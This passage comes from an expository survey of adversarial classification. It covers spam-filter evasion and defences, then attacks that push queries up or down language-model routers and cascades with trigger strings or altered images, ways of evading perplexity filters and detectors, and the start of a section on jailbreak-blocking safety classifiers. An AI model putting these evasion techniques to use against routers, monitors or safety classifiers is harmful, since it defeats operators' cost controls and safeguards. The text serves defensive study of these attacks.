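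Suppose both sides have adjusted until the threshold is 200 emails a day and each infected computer sends 199. Sending more would get the computer caught, and sending fewer would reduce the profit. If lowering the threshold to 150 would flag too many innocent users, the operator has no reason to change it either. The operator should then judge the detector by the damage that 199 emails a day from each infected computer can do, since the impressive results from its first week won't last.

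In simulations, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found that a feature that works well at first may not work in the long term, which matters when the feature is expensive to collect. If no combination of features gives acceptable results at the end point, the operator has to find new ones or make evasion harder. The analysis assumes each side knows what the other gains and loses, but an operator can estimate this only roughly.

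### Retraining

Lowd and Meek regarded frequent retraining as the only effective defence they had found. To test it, they retrained their filters on half of a set of 10,000 recent messages and tested them on the other half. A simulated spammer added random words from a list of 1,000 found using First-N or Best-N, stopping as soon as a message passed. If 100 words weren't enough, the spammer sent the original message.

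The researchers then retrained each filter on its original 500,000 messages and the 5,000 new ones, including the disguised spam. They added several copies of each new message to give the recent mail more influence. The table shows how much more or less spam each filter blocked than the original filter did without an attack.

| Filter and attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
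| Naive Bayes, First-N | 62.5% less | 0.02% more |
| Naive Bayes, Best-N | 87.2% less | 1.4% more |
| Maximum entropy, First-N | 99.8% less | 0.3% more |
| Maximum entropy, Best-N | 99.9% less | 0.15% less |

Retraining restored almost all of both filters' effectiveness without reducing the amount of undisguised spam they caught. It helped the maximum entropy filter most, because that filter had lost nearly all of its effectiveness.

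But the spammer used the same word list before and after retraining. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can learn to recognise a list it has seen, but it didn't test whether retraining can keep up with a spammer who probes the new filter and finds another list. Lowd and Meek said they assumed, and hoped, that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. At the bulk-mail prices given earlier, a new First-N list costs about $2 at most, so a spammer could afford one every day. The researchers also chose the number of copies based on performance on the test messages, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new mail.

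The test also relied on Hotmail users having labelled all 5,000 new messages. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) calls repeated retraining a weak solution because attackers adapt quickly and labelling many new messages is expensive. If the operator pays strangers to label messages, attackers can join in and corrupt the labels.

Li and Vorobeychik instead retrain the filter against a simulated attacker before any real attack. A program takes each known spam message, finds the best disguise against the current filter and adds the disguised message to the training data as spam. It then retrains the filter and repeats the process until it finds no new disguises. No one has to label the disguised messages, because each comes from a message already known to be spam. In their experiments, the process stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. Because every earlier disguise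 stays in the training data, a spammer can't simply return to old words, as the spammer could in the game that never settled.

They argue that retraining just once, even on attack messages, gives little protection. This doesn't contradict Lowd and Meek's results, because the spammer in that test never responded to the retrained filter.

When the process stops, the filter's loss on the training data is an upper limit on the loss that the best possible filter would have against the simulated attacker. This guarantee no longer applies if real attackers find better disguises than the simulation does. The filters still performed fairly well in tests against attackers who behaved differently from the simulated one. But those attackers changed individual features, and a language model that rewrites a whole sales pitch may produce messages quite unlike any in the simulation.

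### Keeping the filter secret

Even if an operator withholds verdicts, a spammer who has an account with the same email provider can still see them, and anyone who sees enough verdicts can copy the filter. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proved that if an operator can efficiently learn to separate good items from bad with a given type of filter, an attacker can efficiently learn the resulting filter as closely as desired. The attacker's task is in one way easier, because a filter of the same type can match the operator's filter exactly, while the operator has to learn to recognise spam from messages that may not fit any simple rule.

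The theorem assumes that the attacker can see how the filter classifies many typical items and knows what kind of filter it is. A fraudster who loses a card with each blocked payment can't easily collect that many results. The attacker also can't copy the filter's use of information they can't see, such as a cardholder's history.

A chosen feature can help for a while if attackers don't know the filter uses it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) simulates an intruder who attacks a valuable server while scanning the rest of the network for other targets. The defender first counts only visits to the server, then also checks what proportion of the intruder's connections fail, since a high proportion suggests malicious scanning. The defender does much better while the intruder doesn't know about the second check. Once the intruder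 finds out and adapts, the defender loses most of that benefit but still does better than by counting visits alone.

Adding noise to the verdicts is less useful. If a filter deliberately gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, an attacker can send each probe nine times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only about 2% of the time. Against naive Bayes, First-N would then need about 28,000 probes instead of 3,083, but these would cost at most $14 at bulk-mail prices. The filter would also misjudge a fifth of everyone else's mail. Lowd and Meek rejected this defence for both reasons.

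The operator could add noise only near the threshold, where the filter is least certain. This causes fewer serious mistakes, but Lowd and Meek point out that it may help the attacker find the threshold. If the same message passes three times and fails twice, the attacker knows it is borderline, which is where First-N needs to start. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who repeated each probe and discarded those with inconsistent answers. Random answers misled an attacker who ignored the noise, but repeating the probes raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%.

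Sending the same message repeatedly doesn't help an attacker if the filter always gives the same answer to the same input. For this reason, *ADS-C* (2026), a method for stopping people from copying a classifier through its answers, makes the distortion in each answer depend on the input. However, a legitimate message that gets the wrong answer will then get it every time. An email filter would also have to give the same answer to near-copies, because otherwise a spammer could change one unimportant word and get a new random answer.

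### Publishing the rule

Secrecy also makes it harder for honest people to comply. Suppose honest newsletters score up to 7 on a spam filter, spam scores at least 9, and any sender can take up to 3 points off a message with reasonable effort, so the operator sets the threshold at 5. If the threshold is public, every honest sender can get below it, while spammers can get no lower than 6.

Now suppose the operator keeps the threshold of 5 secret, and senders believe it is 6. The museum editor rewrites her newsletter until it scores 5.8, and the filter blocks it. The filter also blocks every other newsletter that started between 6 and 7, because their editors stopped just below 6, and those that started between 5 and 6, because their editors saw no need to change them. The editors were wrong only about scores between 5 and 6, but their rewriting moved many more messages into that range.

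In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) defined the *price of opacity* as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. A positive price means the operator makes more mistakes by keeping the rule secret. They found that the price could be large even if people's guesses were quite accurate, and that secrecy harmed qualified people who would have passed under a public rule. In experiments on loan data, where applicants learned about the rule from people they knew, secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections.

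People may also work out a secret rule. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that asked the public to donate their credit records so that it could reverse-engineer the secret score of the credit agency SCHUFA.

Secrecy can also backfire when the rule keeps changing. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled people who don't know the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as students prepare for last year's admission cutoff. If people give each rule 90% of the weight of the one that followed it, the decision-maker can make about ten times as many mistakes as with a public rule. In other cases, the increase depends on how many different kinds of people can make themselves look the same. When the rule is public, someone who can't pass has no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker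 sees their true features. People who are guessing may change their features anyway, so the decision-maker learns less from them. These are worst-case results for decision-makers who don't randomise, and the increase may be much smaller in ordinary cases.

The argument for publication assumes that attackers find it harder to comply than honest people do. In the newsletter example, a spammer who could use a language model to cut 5 points from a score of 9 would get to 4 and pass. With a published threshold, that spammer would know exactly when to stop, while one who wrongly believed the threshold was 6 might stop at 5.9 and fail. Ghalme and colleagues likewise found cases where secrecy reduced errors.

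An operator can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers publishing a set of possible classifiers that includes the real one. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) choose the classifier and the published set together to maximise accuracy, since full disclosure isn't always best. For example, an operator could announce that the threshold is either 5 or 6. Cautious editors and cautious spammers would both aim below 5.

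For spam, the best compromise is probably to publish the requirements that honest senders can meet easily and spammers can't, such as mailing only people who signed up. The operator can keep the filter's word weights secret, because anyone can easily change a message's wording, and doing so doesn't make the message more welcome.

### Random thresholds

A random threshold can discourage an attacker who knows exactly how the filter works. Suppose a fraudster can choose between a mild attack that gains 2 and always passes, and a stronger one that gains 5 but passes only when the operator uses a lax threshold. If the operator always used the lax threshold, the fraudster would choose the stronger attack. Always using a strict threshold would prevent this, but would block honest customers more often.

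Suppose the operator uses the strict threshold with probability *q*, choosing afresh for each attempt. The stronger attack then gains 5 × (1 − *q*) on average. At *q* = 0.6 this equals 2, so the fraudster is indifferent between the two attacks. If the operator uses the strict threshold slightly more than 60% of the time, the mild attack gains more. Honest customers who would fail only the strict threshold now get through almost 40% of the time, though two identical customers may get different answers.

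This works only if a failed attempt uses up the opportunity. If the fraudster gets five free tries, the chance that the stronger attack fails all five times is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%. So it succeeds about 92% of the time and gains 4.6 on average, more than twice as much as the mild attack.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and recommends avoiding randomness where possible. An operator who does use a random threshold could choose it once a day for each account, so that a fraudster would need more accounts to get another chance on the same day.

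Charging for failed attempts also works. If each blocked attempt costs the fraudster *c*, a fraudster who keeps trying until the stronger attack succeeds will fail 1.5 times on average and gain an average of 5 − 1.5*c*. This gain equals 2 when *c* is 2. At any higher cost, the mild attack is the better choice even with unlimited retries.

Theory supports randomisation under some conditions. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best randomised classifier is sometimes more accurate than the best fixed one. It is never less accurate, because a fixed classifier is a randomised one that makes the same choice every time. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, also found that randomness could improve accuracy.

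Dritsoula and colleagues worked out how often a defender should use each threshold. In their game, the attacker keeps the reward from an attack even when the defender detects it, but then pays a penalty. The defender loses what the attacker gains and also pays for false alarms. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender typically has to choose at random among thresholds set on the attacker's reward. Apart from the thresholds at the ends of the range, the probability of each is

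*probability of threshold* = *increase in reward from the previous level* / *penalty for detection*

In one example, an intruder can attack a server up to 100 times, gaining 1 each time, but loses 120 if detected. Each threshold inside the range therefore has a probability of 1/120. One more attack gains the intruder 1 but raises the chance of detection by 1/120, an average loss of 1, so the intruder has no reason to prefer 60 attacks to 61.

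The attacker also randomises, imitating normal users but only at the levels of activity that bring the highest rewards. If the attacker used one of those levels unusually often compared with normal users, the defender would do better to flag it every time, and if unusually rarely, the defender would do better not to flag it.

Dritsoula and colleagues say that this model doesn't fit a filter that blocks spam before anyone sees it, because the spammer then gains nothing from a detected message. The model is better suited to malicious apps, which can make money before an app store removes them. The defender's strategy limits the damage even from an attacker who doesn't behave as the model assumes, because it minimises the defender's worst-case expected loss. But this holds only if the defender has estimated the rewards and penalties correctly.

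Vorobeychik and Li studied how an operator should choose between two filters. They concluded that the operator should use each filter half the time against a targeted attack, even if one is more accurate, but should usually use the more accurate one every time against indiscriminate attacks. They consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and phishing aimed at particular people closer to a targeted one.

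Even when randomising is the best policy, it may achieve little. In the targeted case, the attacker finds an item that gets past one of the two filters. If the operator uses the other filter, the item still passes unless the two disagree about it. If they disagree on a share *d* of items, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − *d*/2. Two filters that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of items, so the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Less accurate filters can disagree more, which makes the attack harder, but they also make more mistakes on ordinary traffic. The analysis covers only two filters, and a larger, more varied set might do better.

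### Raising the cost of each attempt

*Sender reputation* is a record of how an address, domain or account has behaved, which a filter can use when scoring its next message. A spammer whose probes damage that reputation has to rebuild it or replace the address. Rewording the message doesn't repair the reputation, so this defence remains useful when a language model can rewrite spam for a fraction of a cent.

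Retraining is a much stronger defence when testing the new filter is expensive. Suppose a platform suspends an account after seven blocked messages, and a replacement costs $1. First-N needed 3,083 probes against naive Bayes. Even if the filter blocked only half of them, the spammer would use up about 220 accounts, adding about $220 to the price of a word list that cost at most $1.54 at bulk-mail prices. That is still affordable for a campaign of 10 million emails, which costs between $1,000 and $5,000 to send. But if the operator retrains the filter every day and each list works for only one day, the spammer has to pay about $220 a day.

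Account limits also work when attackers know about them. A public cap of 200 emails a day per address would limit a botnet with 121,000 addresses, like Cutwail, to about 24 million emails a day. The spammer could send more only by hijacking more computers.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also suggest using verification to make cheating harder. A loan applicant can easily lie about owning a home if nobody checks, but asking for proof makes the lie harder. The lender doesn't have to check every claim. The researchers' model can estimate how different penalties would change applicants' behaviour.

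These measures also harm honest people. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues note that lists of bad internet addresses block some good traffic and take effort to maintain. A small charity sending its first newsletter has no more history than a spammer with a new account, and a strict limit on new senders will delay both. Reputation can also mislead the filter when a criminal hijacks an established account, because the filter judges the first malicious messages by the owner's good record. The operator can reduce the damage by looking for sudden changes in an account's behaviour, but some messages will probably get through before the operator notices.

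## Attacks on language model routers and cascades

To save money, companies that run language models use gates that score each query and call a strong model only when the score suggests it is needed. A strong model may cost twenty times as much per answer as a weak one, although the weak one handles most questions just as well. Spammers try to avoid escalation because it leads to a stricter check, but language model users have a reason to seek it because it leads to a better answer.

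### Two ways to choose a model

A *router* chooses before any model has answered. It predicts how hard the query is and applies the rule

use the strong model if *predicted difficulty* ≥ *threshold*, otherwise the weak one.

A *cascade* lets the weak model answer first and then measures how confident that model is:

use the strong model if *confidence* < *threshold*, otherwise keep the weak model's answer.

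Suppose an answer costs 0.1 cents from the weak model and 2 cents from the strong model, and 30% of queries go to the strong model. The router then costs 0.67 cents per query on average. The cascade costs 0.70 cents because it runs the weak model on every query, but its decision to call the strong model can be based on the weak model's answer. Sending every query to the strong model would cost 2 cents per query.

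Operators often set the threshold by scoring a sample of queries and choosing what share to escalate. The sample has to resemble real traffic. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, used general chat questions to find thresholds that would send half of all queries to the strong model. The same thresholds sent about 98% of multiple-choice questions and school maths problems to the strong model.

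A cascade also needs a measure of confidence. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) mention four kinds in *Forced Deferral*. The simplest is *token probability*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the cascade can use the probability the model gave to "B" as its measure of confidence.

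For longer answers, the cascade can use *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.6 and the perplexity is about 1.7. A lower perplexity means more confidence. The third method is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree, and the fourth is to ask it how confident it is. Some cascades instead use a separate small model to judge whether the answer is good enough.

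None of these signals directly measures whether the answer is correct. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, repeat it ten times and label it as certain.

### Who gains from escalation

Shafran and colleagues describe two reasons to force escalation. The first is *arbitrage*, getting the strong model's answers at a price based on the weak model's costs. Suppose an application charges 1 cent per query and pays an average of 0.67 cents to answer it, making a profit of 0.33 cents. If a user gets every query escalated, each one costs the application 2 cents, so it loses 1 cent per query. The profit would disappear if about a quarter of all queries came from such users.

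The second reason is to raise the operator's costs, which a competitor might want to do even if it has no use for the answers. The third is to keep a query with the weak model so that someone else gets a worse answer.

An arbitrage attacker risks less by testing a gate than a card thief or a spammer does. A query that fails to reach the strong model still gets an answer from the weak one, so the attacker loses nothing unless the operator watches for attempts.

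Some people who force escalation may be correcting a mistake. Suppose a nurse asks whether a certain tablet can be crushed. The router sends the question to the weak model because it is short and looks easy, but the answer depends on the tablet's coating. If the nurse adds text to make the question look harder, this is gaming, but it also corrects the gate's error, as the museum editor's rewrite did.

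### Making a query look hard

Shafran and colleagues tested whether a *trigger*, a short string of text placed before a query, could make a router send the query to the strong model. They reused each trigger across all queries. They attacked four open-source routers, assuming the attacker could see each router's scores. The table shows the share of the weak model's queries that moved to the strong model, averaged over ten triggers for each router.

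| How the router predicts difficulty | Open-ended questions | Multiple-choice questions | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the query with past queries | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation, which predicts how well each model suits the query | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT, a small language model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, a larger language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

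No query moved in the wrong direction, so the attacker could add the trigger to every query without working out which ones needed it. Simply telling the router that a query was complex did not work well.

The triggers looked like gibberish, but they rarely harmed the answers. Some responses included a remark about the jumbled characters before answering the question. When GPT-4 was the strong model, the triggers raised accuracy on the maths problems from 62–68% to 85–90%. On tests where the weak model was nearly as good as the strong one, users gained little from escalation, though the operator would still have paid for it.

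An attacker who can't see a router's scores can prepare triggers on a different router. Shafran and colleagues did this with a separate trigger for each query. In 31 of 36 combinations of routers and tests, more than half of the weak model's queries went to the strong model instead. That share ranged from 11% to 100%. All four routers came from the same project and were trained on the same human ratings of answers, which probably made it easier for a trigger prepared on one to work on another.

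Tests on commercial services avoid this problem. Around November 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried their 40 triggers on three such services, using 72 open-ended questions.

| Service | Questions sent to the strong model without a trigger | Effect of the triggers on the others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% moved up | from $0.13 to $0.21–0.23 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% moved up | not reported |
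| OpenRouter | 4% | all moved up with 9 triggers, none with the other 31 | from $0.03 to $0.25 when a trigger worked |

NotDiamond was the most resistant router, but it was already sending most questions to the strong model. That left only 13 questions for the triggers to move there, so the success rate represents two or three questions. In a second test, with a different strong model, NotDiamond sent 33 questions to the weak model. The triggers moved four or five of these to the strong model and one or two others from the strong model to the weak one.

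The OpenRouter result shows why an attacker doesn't need a reliable trigger. A user who could see which model had answered could try all 40 triggers on one typical question for at most about 14 cents, then keep one that worked. These services may route queries differently now, and none of the later experiments described here tested a commercial routing service.

### Keeping queries with the weak model

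*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in both directions on the same four open-source routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Some triggers were gibberish that the researchers had prepared using the router's scores, and others were readable sentences. The table shows success rates on school maths problems.

| Router | Moved up, gibberish | Moved up, readable | Moved down, gibberish | Moved down, readable |
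|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with past queries | 90% | 79% | 71% | 18% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99% | 63% | 95% | 77% |
| BERT | 99% | 90% | 74% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 41% | 10% | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues used the four target routers to help prepare the readable triggers, which they present as an attack by someone who knows nothing about the router. The results therefore probably overstate what an outsider could do.

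Moving queries down to the weak model was usually harder than moving them up to the strong one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding text, particularly strange text, makes a query look more complex. Against the Llama router, this sometimes made the attack backfire. On multiple-choice questions, triggers meant to increase the weak model's share of queries reduced it from 50% to 32.5%.

The matrix factorisation router was an exception. Gibberish triggers sent nearly all the maths problems to the weak model, and accuracy fell from 38% to 15%. The weak model alone scored 14%, so the company was paying for a router that barely improved accuracy.

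In this scenario, the attacker intercepts another person's queries and adds the trigger before they reach the router. An attacker with that much control could also change the question itself, which would often do more harm. But rerouting is harder to notice, because the user still gets a relevant answer and may just think the service isn't very good.

### Making the weak model unsure

A cascade judges a query's difficulty partly by how the weak model responds to it, so an attacker has to influence that response. Liu and colleagues did this with cascades that answer questions about images. They shrank each image slightly and put a patterned border around it, leaving the question unchanged. One border, prepared in advance, worked on many images.

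Each cascade paired a small Gemma 4 or Qwen3-VL model with a larger, stronger model from the same family. In most settings, the cascade sent almost every query with the border to the strong model, even when the threshold would normally have escalated only a small share. On one set of university-level questions, the small Gemma model's average probability for its chosen answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04.

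The strong model could still read the image. When the threshold was set to escalate 10% of normal queries, the border raised the Gemma cascade's accuracy from 74% to 90% on a general image test and from 40% to 55% on the university-level questions. Blurring the image had little effect on escalation, so the attack did more than make the picture harder to see.

The attacker didn't need to know the threshold or the confidence measure. The same border lowered the answer's probability, raised its perplexity and made repeated answers agree less, probably because all three measures depend on the same predictions by the weak model. Switching between them would therefore be a poor defence.

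The attacker needed to see the weak model's internal predictions while preparing the border. This is realistic if the operator uses a model that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues suggest that a similar model from the same family could also work, but when they mixed families in their cascades, they changed only the strong model. All the tests used multiple-choice questions, and none used a commercial service.

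### Getting a cascade to accept a wrong answer

In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) tried to make text cascades less accurate as well as more expensive. To make a cascade return a wrong answer, the attacker has to make the weak model answer wrongly and the cascade accept that answer. If the cascade rejects it, the strong model may correct the mistake. Sun and colleagues therefore added text that targeted both the weak model and the small model that judged its answers.

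One test used GPT-2 as the weak model and Microsoft's Phi-3 medium as the strong one to classify news headlines about the price of gold. The researchers could set the attack to prioritise causing wrong answers or raising costs.

| Setting | Accuracy | Average cost per query, in token-cost units |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 13.4 |
| Attack on accuracy | 23% | 7.3 |
| Attack on cost | 63% | 22.5 |

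The attack on accuracy almost halved the cost, because the cascade stopped calling the strong model for queries that needed it. An operator who watched only for rising bills would miss this attack.

Sun and colleagues report that, across all their tests, accuracy fell by up to 84.6% and cost rose by up to 148.9%. These two figures came from opposite settings, not from a single attack. Both are relative changes, so an 84.6% fall from an accuracy of 80% would leave about 12%, and a 148.9% rise makes the cost about two and a half times as high.

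Both figures are for an attacker with full access to the cascade. Many of the cascades also began with very small or old models, such as GPT-2 from 2019, and even random added text noticeably reduced the cascades' accuracy. A newer weak model might be harder to disturb with text, though Liu and colleagues found that being new doesn't protect a model against altered images.

Sun and colleagues also prepared text on open models and used it unchanged against cascades they had built from models available only through commercial interfaces. Accuracy fell from between 91% and 94% to between 74% and 76%. They say the attack also raised costs in this test, but in their figures costs fell by 15% to 45%. The test is therefore evidence that an attacker without access to the target can get wrong answers through, but not that such an attacker can force escalation.

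The researchers also explain when a cascade makes more mistakes than its strong model would alone. For a two-model cascade,

*extra error rate* = *share of queries the weak model answers* × (*weak model's error rate on those queries* − *strong model's error rate on them*)

Suppose a cascade keeps the weak model's answer for 70% of queries. The weak model gets 5% of those queries wrong, and the strong model would get 3% of them wrong. The cascade's error rate is then 1.4 percentage points higher than the strong model's. If an attack makes the cascade keep the weak model's answer for 90% of queries, and the error rates on those queries rise to 60% for the weak model and 20% for the strong model, the difference becomes 36 points.

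The strong model doesn't always do better on the queries the weak model keeps, although Sun and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that it does. In one of their own tests, the cascade scored 78% before the attack while its strong model scored 76% alone, so the weak model must have been right on some queries that the strong one got wrong.

### Filtering out triggers

A defence has to use little compute, because a check that used a lot of compute on every query would cancel the saving from using a weak model. One such defence measures the query's perplexity with a small language model such as GPT-2. Gibberish has high perplexity because language models assign it low probability.

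In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, the perplexity filter caught 97% of queries with triggers and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. They then made triggers that were less surprising, and the filter caught none of them at the same threshold. This change weakened the attack, but not nearly enough to stop it. Against the router that compares queries with past ones, the attack's success rate on maths problems fell from 98% to 70%. In the other combinations of routers and tests, the loss ranged from nothing to 34 percentage points.

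Readable triggers get past the filter without any such change. When Zhang and colleagues set the perplexity threshold high enough to pass all their ordinary queries, at least 93% of attacks with readable triggers still succeeded.

Sun and colleagues tested three filters that remove suspicious text. The most effective one flagged text with unusually few characters per token. At its strictest setting, it stopped about 79% of attacks but interfered with 46% of normal queries. A filter that flagged abnormal patterns of characters interfered with 6.5% of normal queries but stopped only about a quarter of attacks. Real users paste error messages, code and product numbers, so a strict filter would often mistake their queries for attacks.

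Cleaning up images didn't work well either. Liu and colleagues tried compressing them, adding noise and reducing the number of colours. Compression helped most, but still left escalation well above normal.

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to recognise triggers. It compares each new query with four ordinary ones and blocks the new query if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. This takes 0.009 seconds. The detector caught nearly all the triggers in their main tests, but they had trained it on other triggers made by the same three methods, so these results don't show how well it would recognise triggers made in other ways.

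An attacker with full access to the router and the detector prepared triggers to get past both, and 26% to 32% of these attacks succeeded. None succeeded when the attacker could see only the router's and detector's scores. The detector performed much better than the perplexity filter, and the results suggest that an operator should keep the detector's internals private.

When few queries contain triggers, most of the queries the detector flags could be legitimate, even if its false positive rate is low. Zhang and colleagues give its average false positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Suppose 1,000 out of a million queries contain triggers, and the detector catches them all but also flags 2.5% of the rest. It would flag about 25,000 legitimate queries, which would be 96% of all the queries it flagged.

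Shafran and colleagues mention that the operator could instead send flagged queries to the weak model. An honest user with an easy question would then lose nothing, because the weak model would have answered it anyway. Users with hard questions would get worse answers when the detector wrongly flagged their queries, which happened to about 4% of hard queries in a separate test. If 30% of queries are hard, this would affect about 1.2% of all queries.

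When Zhang and colleagues let their four routers vote on each query, the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Like the pair of spam filters in Vorobeychik and Li's analysis, the routers disagreed too rarely about the attacker's inputs for combining them to help.

### Watching how often each user is escalated

An operator can also limit escalation without recognising triggers. Shafran and colleagues suggest identifying users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often and raising their threshold. Banks similarly use running totals against card thieves.

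In the earlier example, the application charged 1 cent per query and had costs of 0.1 and 2 cents. If it uses a router that escalates at most 40% of each user's queries, the average cost can't exceed 0.86 cents, even if every user has a perfect trigger. The application would make less money but would still be profitable, as it would with any limit below about 47%.

A strict limit would also affect honest users whose questions are all hard, such as a mathematician who uses the service only when stuck. The operator could let such users pay extra for the strong model. Charging everyone by the model that answers would remove the reason for arbitrage, but it wouldn't stop someone who intercepts other people's queries and alters them to make them more expensive.

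It also has the same weakness, because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, even one query per account. If each account requires a payment card and a monthly fee, the attacker would probably spend more on accounts than the better answers are worth. Someone who only wants to damage the operator might still pay.

Sun and colleagues also recommend monitoring cascades for abnormal escalation rates. To catch attacks on accuracy, the monitoring has to flag unusually low rates too. In the test with gold headlines, an operator would have seen fewer calls to the strong model and a smaller bill. An operator could confirm the problem by sending a random sample of the weak model's accepted answers to the strong model and counting how often the two disagree.

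### How good the scores are without an attacker

A score that tells the operator little about when to escalate may not be worth defending. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested a measure of agreement called *semantic entropy*. The weak model answers the same question several times, and the system groups the answers by meaning. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

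*H* = −(the sum of *p* × log *p* over all groups)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, *H* is about 0.69.

On school maths problems, semantic entropy was good at finding the weak model's mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.871, which means that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong had higher entropy than one it got right about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Escalating the highest-entropy questions gave up to nine percentage points more accuracy than escalating the same number at random.

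It also seemed to work well on a set of artificial arithmetic questions, but a simple rule that counted the digits and operations in each question did almost exactly as well without calling any model. On those questions, the researchers learned nothing from the extra answers that they couldn't have learned from the question itself. They recommend comparing every escalation signal with a simple estimate of difficulty, which they say earlier studies of cascades had not done.

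A rule that counts digits would be easy to game. A user could ask for 7 × 8 + 0 × 98,765 instead of 7 × 8, which would make the question look harder without changing the answer. So if users have a reason to cheat, a simple rule may be a worse choice than a signal that takes more compute, even if the two work equally well on ordinary traffic.

Asking the weak model the same question many times can also cost more than it saves. Suppose the system collects *k* weak answers to each query, escalates a share *r* of queries, and pays γ times as much for a strong answer as for a weak one. Measured in weak answers, the cascade costs *k* + *r*γ per query, while always using the strong model costs γ. The cascade is cheaper only if

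γ > *k* / (1 − *r*)

If a cascade samples ten answers from the weak model for each query and escalates 30% of queries, it saves money only when the strong model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer as the weak one. If the strong model costs only 12 times as much, the cascade costs 13.6 times the price of a weak-model answer per query, compared with 12 times for the strong model alone.

A score that perfectly identifies the weak model's mistakes may still not show which queries are worth escalating. Escalation helps mainly with questions of medium difficulty, because both models can answer easy ones and both may fail on very hard ones. Pishehvar and colleagues found that on a test about obscure facts, the strong model often didn't know the answer either. A user who forced escalation on that test would often get a more expensive answer that was still incorrect.

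Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, measured this effect more generally. For a cascade with two models, he showed that the accuracy gained by using a score instead of escalating at random, averaged over all possible escalation rates, is

*gain* = *a*(1 − *a*)(*A* − ½) − *b*(1 − *b*)(*B* − ½)

Here *a* and *b* are the accuracies of the weak and strong models, and *A* and *B* are the AUROCs of the confidence score for predicting which questions each model gets right. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one 80%, and *A* is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the strong model's mistakes, *B* is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects difficulty that affects both models, *B* might be 0.75, and the gain falls to 3.2 points. The score predicts the weak model's mistakes equally well in both cases, but in the second the strong model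 also gets more of the escalated questions wrong.

Bouchard then tested nine confidence scores on five sets of questions, using cascades of two models chosen from eight. The cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Confidence scores are therefore useful when nobody is attacking them, though the benefit is sometimes modest.

Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Each extra model also adds a decision that an attacker can target. Sun and colleagues raised costs more by attacking the second stage of three-model cascades than by attacking the first.

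## Language models as safety filters and reviewers

Companies that offer language models also use gates to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Escalation in these gates brings a closer check, unlike in a router, so someone with a harmful request wants a low score. A *jailbreak* is a way of asking that gets a model to give help its maker wants it to refuse, and a *universal* jailbreak works on many different requests.

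### A cheap check on every exchange

In early 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described its first classifiers against jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The paper reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks but refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an updated version of that prototype raised refusals by only 0.38% but required 23% more computation. It presents a replacement that needs much less computation.

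The first stage of the new system is a *linear probe*. As Claude processes an exchange, the probe multiplies each of Claude's internal numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. A maximum entropy spam filter does the same arithmetic with words. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has already computed the numbers. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

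If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second model, trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the second model at 45%. The second model sees the request and the answer together, because some harmful answers look harmless without the request.

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment to see what it would flag. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, the second model would check about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. At most 0.05% of exchanges would be wrongly refused, but most of the refusals could be mistakes. If only 10 of the million exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, 490 of its 500 refusals would be mistakes.

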